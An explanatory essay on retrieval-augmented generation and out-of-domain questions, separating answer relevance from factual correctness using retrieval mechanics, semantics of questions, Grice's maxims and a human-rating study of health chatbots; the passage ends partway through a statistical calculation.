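# Relevance and factual correctness as separate failures of retrieval-augmented generation on out-of-domain questions

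## How a retrieval-augmented system answers, and what lies outside its domain

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches passages relevant to a question from a collection of documents, called the knowledge base, and a language model writes an answer from those passages. Help desks, health information services and company assistants use RAG because it lets a general-purpose model answer from documents that were never in its training data and lets readers check the answer against its source. The name comes from a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues.

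A knowledge base is finite, so people will sometimes ask questions that its documents do not cover. A RAG system may respond with something false, or with something true that does not answer the question. The second failure is easier to overlook because a fact-checker will find nothing wrong. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that human raters scored answers to such questions as less relevant than other answers but about equally correct. The easiest way to see how a system produces a true but irrelevant answer is to follow one question through it.

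### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the documents into passages, or chunks. A neural network called an embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. When a user asks a question, the embedding model converts it into a vector too, and a search program returns the passages whose vectors are closest. The language model receives the question and these passages and writes an answer.

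Chithari, Young and colleagues (2026), in *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*, describe a working system of this kind at the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of biological molecules. The archive's American staff received about 19,000 messages from depositing scientists in 2025. The system splits the archive's documentation into 2,000-character chunks, each overlapping the next by 400 characters, and uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to convert them into vectors. If the user asks a follow-up question, one copy of the language model GPT-4.1-mini first rewrites it so that it makes sense on its own. The system then finds the 30 chunks nearest to the question and keeps eight, balancing closeness against variety to avoid filling the space with near-duplicates. Another copy of GPT-4.1-mini receives those eight chunks, with instructions to use them and cite the documents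 they came from.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?*, write the whole process as a product of two probabilities:

$$P(a \mid q, D) = P_\phi(D^r \mid q)\; P_\theta(a \mid q, D^r)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $D$ is the knowledge base, $D^r$ is the set of $k$ passages that the retriever $\phi$ selects from it, and $a$ is the answer that the language model $\theta$ writes. The knowledge base affects the answer only through $D^r$, so the model has to rely on those passages and what it learned in training.

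The chance of retrieving a given passage $d$ rises with its similarity to the question:

$$P_\phi(d \mid q) \propto \exp\big(S(E(d), E(q))\big)$$

$E$ is the embedding model, and $S$ is usually cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. If every passage in the knowledge base became less similar to the question by the same amount, the common factor in this expression would cancel, each passage would keep its old probability, and the same passages would come back. Retrieval ranks passages against one another, so it still returns the top-ranked ones when the knowledge base doesn't cover the question and every passage is far from it.

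Nearest-passage search always returns something unless the operator sets a minimum score. Actian's *Score threshold search*, a documentation page for a commercial vector database, states that without a threshold, the search returns results up to its limit, however irrelevant they are. Cloudflare's *Retrieval configuration* lists a maximum number of results for its search product and, as a separate setting, a "match threshold" between 0 and 1 that a passage must reach.

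The threshold is hard to set because a small change can exclude every passage. For one well-aimed query, *SeekerGym* (2026), a test of how well AI agents search for information, reports that a threshold of 0.60 let three passages through, 0.65 let through only the best, and 0.70 let through none, because the best passage scored 0.697. Retrieving a fixed number of results is also a problem, because some questions have many relevant passages and others have few. *Evaluation of LLMs in retrieving food and nutritional context for RAG systems* (2026) uses the data to choose the threshold. It computes the distances between all the vectors in the database, tests the mean distance and the values one standard deviation to either side, and keeps whichever retrieves best. A threshold chosen this way suits one embedding model and one collection, and shouldn't be expected to work for others.

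Systems vary a lot in what they do when the passages they retrieve don't contain the answer. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) compares several retrieval designs on 51 questions, five of which had no answer in the document. The system that used vector search answered four of the five anyway. One that ranked passages by keywords shared with the question answered two. An "agentic" system, in which the language model runs its own searches, answered none of them, but it also declined eight questions that did have answers. Five questions are far too few to rank the designs, but they show that a system can still answer after a failed search.

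Suppose a health department runs a chatbot whose knowledge base consists of questions and answers about COVID-19 vaccines, and someone asks it how long flu stays contagious. None of the documents contains the answer, but several mention flu because people often ask whether they can get both shots together. The system retrieves these passages because they are the closest match to the question. The model uses them to reply that a person can get the flu vaccine and the COVID-19 vaccine at the same visit. The reply is true and supported by the retrieved text, but it doesn't answer the question.

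A threshold might well have let this through, since a passage about flu shots is fairly close to a question about flu. Real systems have the same weak point. The COVID-19 system that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues built stores expert question-and-answer pairs, and its retriever compares the user's question with the stored *questions*. It takes the ten closest, another model reorders them, and the best three go to GPT-4o along with their answers. Those answers may not fit the user's question, because two questions that share most of their words can need entirely different answers.

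### Four senses of "outside the domain"

People who call the flu question "out-of-domain" may mean any of four things, and each calls for a different check.

They may mean that the question is off-topic, because the chatbot is about COVID-19 vaccines and flu is another disease. Judging this takes only a description of the chatbot's subject. The Protein Data Bank's help desk runs such a check before retrieval. As Chithari and colleagues describe it, GPT-4.1-mini classifies each message as on-topic or off-topic without consulting the documents. Questions about depositing structures, data formats and methods in structural biology go through, while sales pitches and job applications do not. Researchers also use topic as a convenient stand-in for domain when they build test sets. For their main tests, which span 16 domains, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues took each domain's out-of-domain questions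 from the other domains, so a question about chess or cooking would count as outside a knowledge base on vaccines.

They may mean that the knowledge base cannot support an answer. This is how Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues define the term, and it is the most useful sense for deciding whether a system with fixed documents should answer at all. The flu question is out-of-domain because no document gives the contagious period. Its subject has nothing to do with it. Li and colleagues have a formal version. They define the relevance of a knowledge base to a question as the largest gain in the chance of a correct answer that any selection of its documents could give any language model in some class:

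$$r(q \mid D) = \sup_{\theta}\Big\{\sup_{D^r \subseteq D} P_\theta(\text{correct} \mid q, D^r) - P_\theta(\text{correct} \mid q)\Big\}$$

A question is "in-knowledge" if $r$ is above zero and "out-of-knowledge" otherwise. Under this definition, documents count if they help, even if they don't contain the answer, so a passage with a lucky hint makes a question in-knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that $r$ is impossible to compute in general because it ranges over every selection of documents. In their experiments, they instead label questions by source. Questions from MedQA-US, a medical exam dataset, count as in-knowledge for a set of medical textbooks because the dataset's makers built it from those textbooks. Labels made this way contain errors, which matter when such datasets are used to score systems.

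A narrower problem is that the passages retrieved for a particular question may not contain an answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, give the definition that later papers build on. A question $Q$ with retrieved passages $C$ has sufficient context if and only if there exists an answer $A'$ that is a plausible answer to $Q$ given the information in $C$. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about where someone was born. It need not be true, so the context is still sufficient if a retrieved passage gives the wrong birthplace. Joren and colleagues chose this definition because they wanted a label that a system could assign while running, when there is no correct answer to compare with.

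The standard is otherwise strict. A system may combine facts from several passages, but it may not fill in a missing one. Bob's birthplace can't be inferred from the fact that his mother was born in New York, but it can be inferred from passages stating that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Ambiguous passages are also insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient with the added fact that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages fail too, as does the passage about getting two vaccines at one visit, because no number of days can be inferred from it.

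If the knowledge base cannot support an answer, no selection of its passages can be sufficient. Even when it can support one, the retrieved passages may be insufficient because a search can miss what is there. Insufficient context is common even on questions that a dataset's makers consider answerable. Joren and colleagues used the "answerable" part of Musique, whose questions each require two to four steps of reasoning and come with 20 text snippets. Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted to apply the definition of sufficient context, judged the context insufficient in 55.4% of cases.

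Finally, a question can be out of bounds because the operator does not permit an answer, even if the documents support one. The Protein Data Bank's knowledge base includes internal material on how its staff process submissions, which helps the model explain the procedure to outsiders. According to Chithari and colleagues, the system's standing instructions list eleven categories of forbidden content, including staff names and internal system identifiers. If a depositor asks for the name of the person handling a submission, a retrieved passage may contain it, but the system is not allowed to give it.

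### Support and permission as two axes

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues use two of these distinctions, whether the knowledge base supports an answer and whether the operator's policy permits one, and assign a response to each combination.

| | Policy allows an answer | Policy restricts an answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge base supports an answer** | Answer, grounded in the documents | Refuse, through a policy layer |
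| **Knowledge base does not support an answer (out-of-domain)** | Decline or redirect | Decline, and optionally flag |

The query "Is it safe for my teen to get the vaccine?", from their COVID-19 data, belongs at the top left if the documents cover teenagers. The name of a Protein Data Bank staff member belongs at the top right. The flu question belongs at the bottom left, where the chatbot should say that its documents do not cover flu and perhaps point to a source that does. A query from their substance use data about the best way to hide marijuana use from the authorities belongs at the bottom right. A public health agency would presumably not want it answered, even if a stray document explained how.

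As the table shows, one filter cannot catch both harmful and out-of-domain questions. Content filters look for toxic or dangerous requests, so the flu question, which is neither, would pass any of them. A hostile message can also be answerable. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested their system on messages from a real attack on a COVID-19 vaccine chatbot by users of the forum 4chan. On inspection, they found that the knowledge base could answer some of the messages, so they labelled a sample of 201 by hand.

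Topic has no row or column in the table, and I think rightly so.

An operator who wants a chatbot to discuss only vaccines, whatever its documents contain, is making a policy decision, which the right-hand column covers. A more serious gap is that the table omits the retrieval step. Using the table requires knowing what the knowledge base supports, but a running system has only the passages it retrieved.

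### Hard cases

One query in the COVID-19 data of Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues reads "Can I get the vax if I have fibromyalgia?" Suppose the documents never mention fibromyalgia. The question is still on topic, so it passes a topic check, and the search will find plenty of passages about who can get the vaccine. Whether the knowledge base supports an answer depends on the wording of those passages. A statement that adults with any chronic illness can get the vaccine covers fibromyalgia, provided the system may assume that fibromyalgia is a chronic illness, but a statement that the vaccine is safe for people with *some* chronic illnesses does not. Joren and colleagues would also call the passages insufficient if applying the general statement to fibromyalgia required specialized knowledge that the passages lack.

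Language models handle these near misses badly. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about drugs and diseases, with "not enough information" among the options. Some pages named the disease, some named only its broader family (hyperlipidemia when the answer was familial hyperlipidemia, for example), and some named neither. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, declined to answer 83.8% of the time when the page named neither, but only 55.3% of the time when it named only the family. When it did answer from a family-only page, it was right 59.4% of the time. To check that the family name was the cause, Rayeed and colleagues edited pages that named the disease. Replacing the disease name with the family name led to a rate of declining 17.4 percentage points lower than deleting the sentence did. The models were all small. The largest, with 14 billion parameters,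 showed the same pattern, but how far it holds for the strongest current models is an open question.

Tests can create this situation deliberately. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026), a study of RAG for repairing failures in a large computer-controlled system, includes one set-up in which the knowledge base mentions the symptom but lacks the repair procedure, and another in which it lacks both. A topic check can detect at most the second case.

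Conversely, a document in the knowledge base may answer an off-topic question. If the vaccine chatbot's knowledge base included a leaflet comparing flu with COVID-19 that gave flu's contagious period, the flu question would be in-domain. A topic check would still reject it, and the user would lose a good answer. Test sets that take their out-of-domain questions from other subjects rely on such leaflets being rare. The answerable 4chan messages suggest that this assumption should be checked, at least for knowledge bases assembled from many sources.

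The retriever can also miss the evidence for questions that the collection covers. *TriageRAG* (2026) measures how often this happens, using questions that a model generated from passages in the collection, so that each question had a source. The retriever found the evidence for 84–89% of the questions in computer science and science, but in medicine it retrieved the source passage for only 48%. All these medical questions are in-domain by the knowledge-base definition, but the model would have answered about half of them without the passage it needed.

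A system should search again when it has missed a passage, but this does not help when the fact is absent. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) separates the two cases on questions that require several steps. When the needed passage had not been retrieved, searching again and reordering the results raised accuracy by 25.3%. When the passage had been retrieved but did not contain the needed fact, a new search barely changed accuracy (−0.5%). The two cases are hard to tell apart when the system is running, because in both the model has some passages and the answer is not in them. A system that declines to answer at that point will sometimes tell a user that the documents do not cover something they do cover, so "I could not find this" is safer wording.

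Questions with a false premise are the hardest to classify as in-domain or out-of-domain. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had GPT-4o write hostile queries for the vaccine chatbot to serve as out-of-domain examples. One is "Do COVID vaccines install microchips?" Another asks how the vaccines cause changes in DNA that lead to cancer. The answer to the microchip question is no, and a decent vaccine knowledge base may well support it. The DNA question has a false premise, so no document can explain how the changes happen. But if a document states that the vaccines do not alter DNA, the system can use it to correct the premise, which is surely what the person asking needs. It makes sense to treat such a question as in-domain when the documents contradict the premise, and as out-of-domain when they don't address it. Joren and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding the false-premise questions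 from one of their datasets.

In *ELOQ*, Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025) distinguish questions with false premises from "out-of-scope" questions, for which a retrieved document looks similar to the question but lacks the answer. "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die" has a false premise, since he died in New York. Their out-of-scope example asks how Justin Jefferson's catching ability influenced the Minnesota Vikings' decision to draft him "despite his lack of speed", and is paired with a news article that never discusses the decision. The two kinds can overlap, since the Jefferson question also assumes that he was slow. The overlap comes from how Peng and colleagues made their questions. They had a language model list the claims in an article, hid some of them, asked the model to guess the hidden ones without seeing the article, and wrote questions from the guesses that the article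 did not support. A question built on an unsupported guess can easily include that guess as a premise, so a detector trained on such questions may learn to spot odd premises as much as missing answers.

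## What it means for an answer to be relevant, correct or supported

The chatbot's reply to the flu question, about getting two vaccines at one visit, passes some tests of a good answer and fails others. Each test compares a different pair of things. An answer is correct if what it states is true of the world, grounded if the retrieved passages support it, and relevant if it addresses the question. Passage relevance is how well the passages fit the question, so it measures the search and doesn't depend on what the model then writes.

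| Property | What it compares | The flu reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Answer and world | Passes: a person can get both vaccines at one visit |
| Groundedness | Answer and passages | Passes: a retrieved passage states this |
| Relevance | Answer and question | Fails: it gives no information about the contagious period |
| Passage relevance | Passages and question | Fails: the passages mention flu but not how long it spreads |

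Researchers use these words inconsistently. *RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024), a set of 100,000 examples for testing RAG evaluation methods, treats "adherence", "faithfulness", "groundedness" and "attribution" as names for one property. It defines "relevance" as the share of the retrieved text that is useful for answering the question. It also measures how much of the retrieved text the answer uses ("utilization") and how much of the *useful* text it uses ("completeness"). None of these four measures compares the answer directly with the question. In the flu case, the passages would score zero for relevance and the reply would pass for adherence. Completeness would be undefined because its denominator, the amount of useful text, would be zero. A "relevance" score may therefore describe the passages or the answer, depending on the definition used.

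An answer can be grounded in the retrieved passages but false, or true but unsupported by them. In *GroUSE* (2024), Muller, Loison and colleagues wrote 144 small tests for LLM judges, which are language models prompted to score other models' answers. In one type of test, the passages contain an absurd claim that answers the question, and the answer repeats it. A good judge should give that answer full marks for faithfulness, because the test checks that the judge ignores its own knowledge of what is plausible. A model might also give flu's contagious period from what it learned in training. The statement could be true, but no passage would support it and a reader could not trace it to a source. Muller and colleagues also require the right citation, so a true statement that cites the wrong document fails their test of faithfulness.

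### Relevance as ruling out possibilities

Philosophers of language have an exact version of the vague definition "how far an answer addresses the question". It starts from three postulates that Charles Hamblin proposed in 1958 and that Groenendijk and Stokhof develop in *Questions*. First, an answer is a statement, even when the speaker utters only a word or phrase. Second, the possible answers to a question exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Third, knowing what a question means is knowing what would count as an answer to it.

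A question therefore divides the ways the world might be into cells that do not overlap, one cell for each complete answer. Mathematicians call such a division a partition. Write $B_1, B_2, \dots$ for the cells and $p$ for the set of possibilities in which a given answer is true. Then:

- the answer is *complete* if $p$ lies inside a single cell ($p \subseteq B_i$ for some $i$);
- it is at least *partial* if it rules out one or more cells ($p \cap B_i = \varnothing$ for some $i$);
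- it is *irrelevant* if it rules out none ($p \cap B_i \neq \varnothing$ for every $i$).

Suppose the flu question has one cell for each whole number of days. "Seven days" is a complete answer. "Less than two weeks" is a partial answer because it rules out every cell from fourteen days up. "You can get both vaccines at the same visit" could be true whether flu stays contagious for two days or twenty, so it rules out no cells and is irrelevant.

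An answer doesn't have to be true under these definitions. "Ninety days" is a complete but false answer to the flu question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* uses the example "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" Most theorists would call "Gerald Ford was the President" an answer, but the correct answer is Jimmy Carter.

The same notation can express the other properties, although Groenendijk and Stokhof do not use it this way. Let $w$ be the actual world, and let $C$ be the set of possibilities in which everything in the retrieved passages is true. An answer is correct if $w \in p$. It is grounded if $C \subseteq p$, meaning that it is true in every possibility where the passages are true. The passages are relevant if they rule out at least one cell.

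Suppose the passages rule out none of the cells, as in the flu case. Then $C$ overlaps every cell. A grounded answer is true throughout $C$, so $p$ also overlaps every cell, which makes the answer irrelevant. No answer can therefore be both grounded and relevant when the passages have no bearing on the question. The model can go beyond the passages, say something they support that doesn't answer the question, or decline. An instruction to use only the passages removes the first option, so a model that obeys it and tries never to decline can only give an irrelevant reply.

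By the same reasoning, an answer can be both complete and grounded only if $C$ lies inside a single cell, which is close to what Joren and colleagues mean by sufficient context. The argument requires the passages to be consistent. If they contradict one another, $C$ is empty and every answer would count as grounded under the formula.

Groenendijk and Stokhof also rank answers. One answer is better than another if it rules out more cells, or if it rules out the same cells with less surplus information. "Seven days, and you can get both vaccines at the same visit" is therefore a complete answer with surplus information. In one test, Muller and colleagues expect a judge to score such an answer below the maximum of 5 for relevancy, even though it contains the right response. A middling score on such a scale could mean either a complete answer with surplus information or a partial answer.

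Partitions suit some questions badly. Groenendijk and Stokhof give the example "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" Most people who ask this would be satisfied with the name of one shop, but if each cell of the partition is a full list of the shops that sell Italian newspapers, naming one shop is only a partial answer. Help desks probably get many questions like this, such as where to get a flu shot.

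A later theory, inquisitive semantics, handles them better by counting a response as an answer if it settles the issue that the question raises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this theory represents a question by the set of all statements that would settle it, and any statement stronger than one in the set is also in it. The statements can overlap, so naming any one shop can count as a full answer. The flu reply does not settle the issue, so it fails on either theory.

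### What a listener expects

People who ask questions expect more from an answer than a logical connection to the question. Grice (1975) argued in *Logic and Conversation* that people in conversation normally expect one another to cooperate, and he sorted these expectations into four categories. Quality covers trying to say what is true. Relation has one maxim, "Be relevant." Quantity covers how much to say, and Manner covers how clearly to say it.

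Grice's comparison with baking shows why truth and relevance need separate maxims. A helper who hands over salt when the cook needs sugar breaks the counterpart of Quality. One who hands over an oven cloth while the cook is still mixing breaks the counterpart of Relation, even though the cloth is good and may be needed later. The flu reply likewise breaks Relation.

Quality's second rule is not to say anything for which one lacks adequate evidence. This rule corresponds to groundedness, since a lucky guess would be true and still break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* notes that the rule can conflict with Quantity's demand for enough information. A RAG system with useless passages faces the same conflict, because the user wants a number of days and the system has no evidence for one. Grice distinguishes this case from that of a speaker who is unwilling to go on and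 says so ("my lips are sealed"). The first case corresponds to the support axis of Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' table, and the second to the permission axis.

Grice also explains how a true reply can mislead. Listeners assume that a speaker is being relevant, so they look for a meaning that would make the reply fit. In Grice's example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank and is told that he "hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker has suggested much more than the literal fact that the friend has not been to prison.

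Suppose someone with fibromyalgia asks the vaccine chatbot whether they can have the vaccine, and it replies that people with chronic illnesses are at higher risk from COVID-19. The person could easily take this as a yes. A fact-checker who checks each statement in the reply would find nothing false, even if the implied "yes" were wrong. A true but irrelevant answer can therefore do harm even when it scores high on correctness.

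Grice found relevance "exceedingly difficult" to analyse, partly because the subject of a conversation can legitimately change. Information scientists, who study how people search for documents, face the same difficulty. They distinguish between matching a query's topic and meeting the searcher's need, because a document can be on topic and still be useless to the searcher. Muller and colleagues similarly distinguish "relevant" information, which helps answer the question, from "related" information, which concerns the same matter without answering it. The passages retrieved for the flu question are related but not relevant.

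A person's need can also be wider than their question. In one of Grice's examples, retold in the Stanford entry on him, a person says they are low on petrol and is told there is a station around the corner. The person asked nothing, so there is no partition to apply, but the reply is useful if the station is open. Someone who asks how long flu is contagious may want to know whether to visit an elderly parent on Saturday, and "Put the visit off if you still have a fever" might serve them better than a number. Evaluators who ask for "relevance" without saying which sense they mean can expect raters to differ. The flu reply matches the topic, doesn't answer the question and probably doesn't meet the need, so one rater might give it a 3 and another a 1.

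### Two meanings of "correct"

An answer can be true or false and relevant or irrelevant, which makes four combinations. Here is an example of each for the flu question.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Most adults with flu can infect others for up to about a week after falling ill." | "You can get the flu vaccine and the COVID-19 vaccine at the same visit." |
| **False** | "Flu stops being contagious as soon as the fever starts." | "You must wait a month between the flu vaccine and the COVID-19 vaccine." |

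An answer in any of these cells can be grounded or ungrounded. The true and relevant answer is grounded if a passage gives the contagious period, and ungrounded if it comes only from the model's training. The false claim about fever is grounded if a leaflet in the knowledge base contains the same mistake, and the claim about waiting a month is grounded if the leaflet still gives that outdated advice. In both cases the system has reported its source accurately, and the error is in the source. The true and irrelevant reply would be ungrounded if the model had produced it without a passage about getting vaccines together.

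Someone could object that the top right cell should be empty, because in ordinary English a "correct answer" is a true statement that also answers the question. A teacher who asked how long flu stays contagious and got the reply about vaccines would mark it wrong. The 1978 example supports this reading, since "Someone over three inches tall was the President" is true, but most theorists would deny that it is an answer, let alone a correct one. On this usage correctness entails relevance, so Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues could not have found that relevance fell while correctness held steady.

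The objection is right about how people use the phrase, but it doesn't undermine what Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found. They wanted to know whether the content of each answer met scientific and medical standards, and their LLM judge scored this without seeing the question. They were therefore measuring correctness statement by statement, which in the notation above requires only that $w \in p$. A correct answer in the teacher's sense must also lie inside one of the question's cells. Relevance and correctness can vary independently only on the statement-by-statement reading. On the teacher's reading, an irrelevant answer can never be correct, but the two properties still differ because a relevant answer can be false.

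The teacher's sense of correctness suits a test with an answer key. Muller and colleagues cite a survey of RAG evaluation that defines correctness this way, as the accuracy of a response against a reference response. The resulting score estimates how often users get what they asked for. But it counts both the harmless vaccine reply and a false claim about fever as incorrect, so a developer who sees a low score cannot tell whether the system is making false claims or failing to answer the question. Scoring also requires a reference answer, which test makers may not have for questions outside the knowledge base.

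Judging the correctness of each statement separately suits a health department that worries about harm, because a false medical claim can hurt a reader whatever the question was. But a system could get a perfect score by outputting true sentences at random, so this kind of correctness score needs a relevance score alongside it to show whether answers are useful.

A judgement of correctness also cannot ignore the question completely. "No" and "about a week" are neither true nor false without a question, which is why Hamblin's first postulate treats such fragments as full statements. Even a whole sentence may depend on its setting. Grice notes that "He is in the grip of a vice" could describe a bad habit or a trapped hand, and that a listener needs to know who "he" is and when the speaker said it. A judge who sees only the answer can score the vaccine reply, which spells out its subject, but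 would struggle to score "Yes, that's safe."

*TruthfulQA* (2021) tests whether language models repeat common human falsehoods. It scores truthfulness and informativeness separately, a precursor to the split between correctness and relevance. An answer counts as truthful if and only if it avoids asserting a false statement, so a model that replied "No comment" to everything would be perfectly truthful but uninformative.

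*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) includes instructions for human raters using this test. In their example, a question about what happens if you smash a mirror, "7 years of bad luck" is informative but not truthful, while "I am not sure" is truthful but not informative. The instructions also class anything entirely off-topic as uninformative, so the flu reply would presumably count as truthful and uninformative. "I don't know" would get the same scores, although the two replies affect the user very differently.

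### Hard cases for the definitions

A system that declines by saying "I could not find this in the documents" does not rule out any number of days, so under the partition definition its reply is as irrelevant as the vaccine reply. Averaging relevance over all responses would therefore penalise a system for declining honestly. Muller and colleagues avoid this by leaving answer relevancy undefined unless the answer contains a response to the question. They use separate yes-or-no scores for whether the system was right to answer or to decline. If the system declines and then adds something, they also score whether the addition is useful.

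Safe generalities cause the opposite problem. "Flu is contagious for a limited time" is strictly a partial answer, because it rules out flu being contagious forever, but nobody who asked the question thought that it was. The remedy is to count only the possibilities still open for the person asking. Some theories of questions can already do this, because they model a conversation as the set of possibilities compatible with what the speakers have established so far. The generality rules out nothing in that set. The remark about the President's height fails for the same reason, although the Stanford entry on questions reports one dissenter, Braun, who counts it as a correct answer. Vague but true health advice can likewise score highly for correctness, so a relevance score needs to be strict enough to catch it.

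A system may give a true answer to a similar question instead of the one the user asked. This is a particular risk when the retriever matches the user's question against stored questions, as in the COVID-19 system. Whether the answer helps depends on how the two questions are related. Groenendijk and Stokhof define one question as entailing another if every complete answer to the first also completely answers the second. "Which chronic illnesses rule out the vaccine?" entails "Does fibromyalgia rule out the vaccine?", so a full list answers both. "Does diabetes rule out the vaccine?" is just as close in wording but does not entail the fibromyalgia question. If its stored answer names its subject, as in "People with diabetes can have the vaccine", the answer is true but irrelevant. If the stored answer is only "Yes, you can", the user will take it to be about fibromyalgia, and it may then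 be false.

Whether correcting a false premise counts as answering the question depends on the version of the theory. Suppose someone asks how COVID-19 vaccines change DNA and is told that they don't. The Stanford entry calls this reply a corrective answer, and most theorists do not count it as a direct answer. Groenendijk and Stokhof, however, allow for a special cell containing all the possibilities in which the question's presupposition is false. The correction picks out that cell and rules out all the others, so it is as informative as any answer could be. An evaluation of a health chatbot should use this version, because otherwise a system would lose marks for relevance when it corrected a dangerous mistake.

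Opinion questions may have no true answer. The COVID-19 data contain the query "Are some religions false?" A reply to it can be relevant, but no scientific standard settles whether it is correct. In their human and LLM evaluations, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues marked 18 cases "N/A" for correctness because nobody could assess them scientifically. *TruthfulQA* is stricter and counts claims that are true only within a belief system, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", as false. The choice affects the score of a system that gets many such questions, because the first rule leaves the answers out of the average and the second counts them as errors. A system can avoid the error by reporting who holds a view. Anyone can check the statement "Astrologers say that Libras are friendly", but it is less relevant to the question because it leaves open whether Libras are friendly.

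## The experiment that measured relevance and correctness separately

Researchers need to score the same answers for both relevance and correctness to find out whether one can fail without the other in practice. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues did this with two health knowledge bases, one on COVID-19 vaccines and one on substance use. The COVID-19 ratings showed the pattern already described, with lower relevance but similar correctness. The substance use results are less clear, and when a stronger model wrote the answers, correctness fell at least as much as relevance.

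Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues presented the study at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, but the models that generated the answers date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models might well behave differently.

### Where the questions came from

The COVID-19 questions came from logs of real conversations with VIRA, a vaccine chatbot that Johns Hopkins University runs with IBM Research. Johns Hopkins states that its professionals approve all of VIRA's answers, so the text that the system retrieved should have been reliable. According to Johns Hopkins' data sheet for the logs, *Vaccine Information Resource Assistant (VIRA) Conversation Corpus*, the university automatically removed names, addresses and other identifying details.

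For the in-domain group, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues picked 150 of the COVID-19 queries at random and had GPT-4o rewrite each as either a direct question or a request beginning with something like "Explain". GPT-4o had to reuse as few of the original words as possible, because otherwise the retriever could have found the stored question by matching its wording. Each rewritten question presumably still had a close counterpart in the knowledge base, with an approved answer attached. Real users' questions rarely match stored ones this well, so this group is close to a best case.

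The out-of-domain group consisted of 150 unique messages from the 4chan attack on the chatbot. The two groups therefore differ in style as well as in whether the documents support an answer. The in-domain questions are tidy and polite because GPT-4o wrote them, while the 4chan messages are noisy and hostile, and many are statements. A statement has no set of possible answers, so a rater can only judge whether the reply responds sensibly to it. Some of the difference in relevance may come from this difference in style. The experiment did not test polite, well-formed questions that the documents don't cover, such as the one about flu.

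The substance use study was smaller, with 75 queries in each group. Its knowledge base held 629 question-and-answer pairs from sources such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the World Health Organization. The 4chan attack was about vaccines, so the out-of-domain queries in this study probably came from the hostile queries GPT-4o had written about drugs.

### Writing and scoring the answers

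The system retrieved stored question-and-answer pairs as described earlier, and a language model used them to write a reply of at most three sentences. GPT-4o wrote the COVID-19 replies, and GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model, wrote the substance use replies.

The researchers instructed the generator not to refuse, so the experiment measures how good the answers are when a system answers nearly everything, but doesn't measure how often an ordinary system would have declined. GPT-4o answered 281 of the 300 COVID-19 queries on the first pass and 16 more after repeated attempts, and it never answered the other three. The result doesn't depend on the extra attempts. For the 281 queries answered on the first pass, human raters scored relevance at 4.73 for in-domain answers and 4.46 for out-of-domain answers, and correctness at 4.34 and 4.36.

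Ten annotators scored the COVID-19 answers for relevance and correctness on scales from 1 to 5, and two of them rated each answer. To check how well the annotators agreed, the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers removed annotators whose average kappa was below 0.20, following a rule they had registered in advance. That left seven annotators for relevance and six for correctness. The removals left 21 relevance scores and 38 correctness scores without either of their raters, so those answers were rated again.

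A threshold of 0.20 is low, so it is a little worrying that four of the ten annotators fell below it on correctness. Removing annotators also left many scores resting on one person's opinion. If the researchers paired annotators at random, about 47% of answers lost one of their two relevance raters and 53% lost one of their two correctness raters. Random pairing would also mean that 20 answers lost both relevance raters and 40 lost both correctness raters, close to the actual 21 and 38. The removals barely affected the means, though. With all ten annotators included, relevance was 4.70 in-domain and 4.38 out-of-domain, and correctness was 4.33 for both.

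### What the human raters found

The table gives the human ratings, with standard deviations in brackets. The gaps, intervals and effect sizes are calculated from those figures and do not appear in the paper.

| | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Gap | Approximate 95% interval | Effect size | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 relevance | 4.71 (0.51) | 4.37 (0.88) | 0.34 | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.00004 |
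| COVID-19 correctness | 4.43 (0.67) | 4.38 (0.75) | 0.05 | −0.12 to 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.571 |
| Substance use relevance | 3.03 (1.56) | 2.31 (1.36) | 0.72 | 0.25 to 1.19 | 0.49 | 0.001 |
| Substance use correctness | 4.33 (0.97) | 4.09 (1.10) | 0.24 | −0.09 to 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.064 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. The effect size is the gap divided by the pooled standard deviation, which shows how large the gap is compared with the ordinary spread of scores. The interval gives a range of plausible values for the true gap:

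$$(\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a group's mean, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of answers in it. For COVID-19 correctness, the researchers left out the 18 "N/A" answers mentioned earlier. Nearly all of these seem to have been replies to 4chan messages, so the calculation uses 150 in-domain answers and 132 out-of-domain ones:

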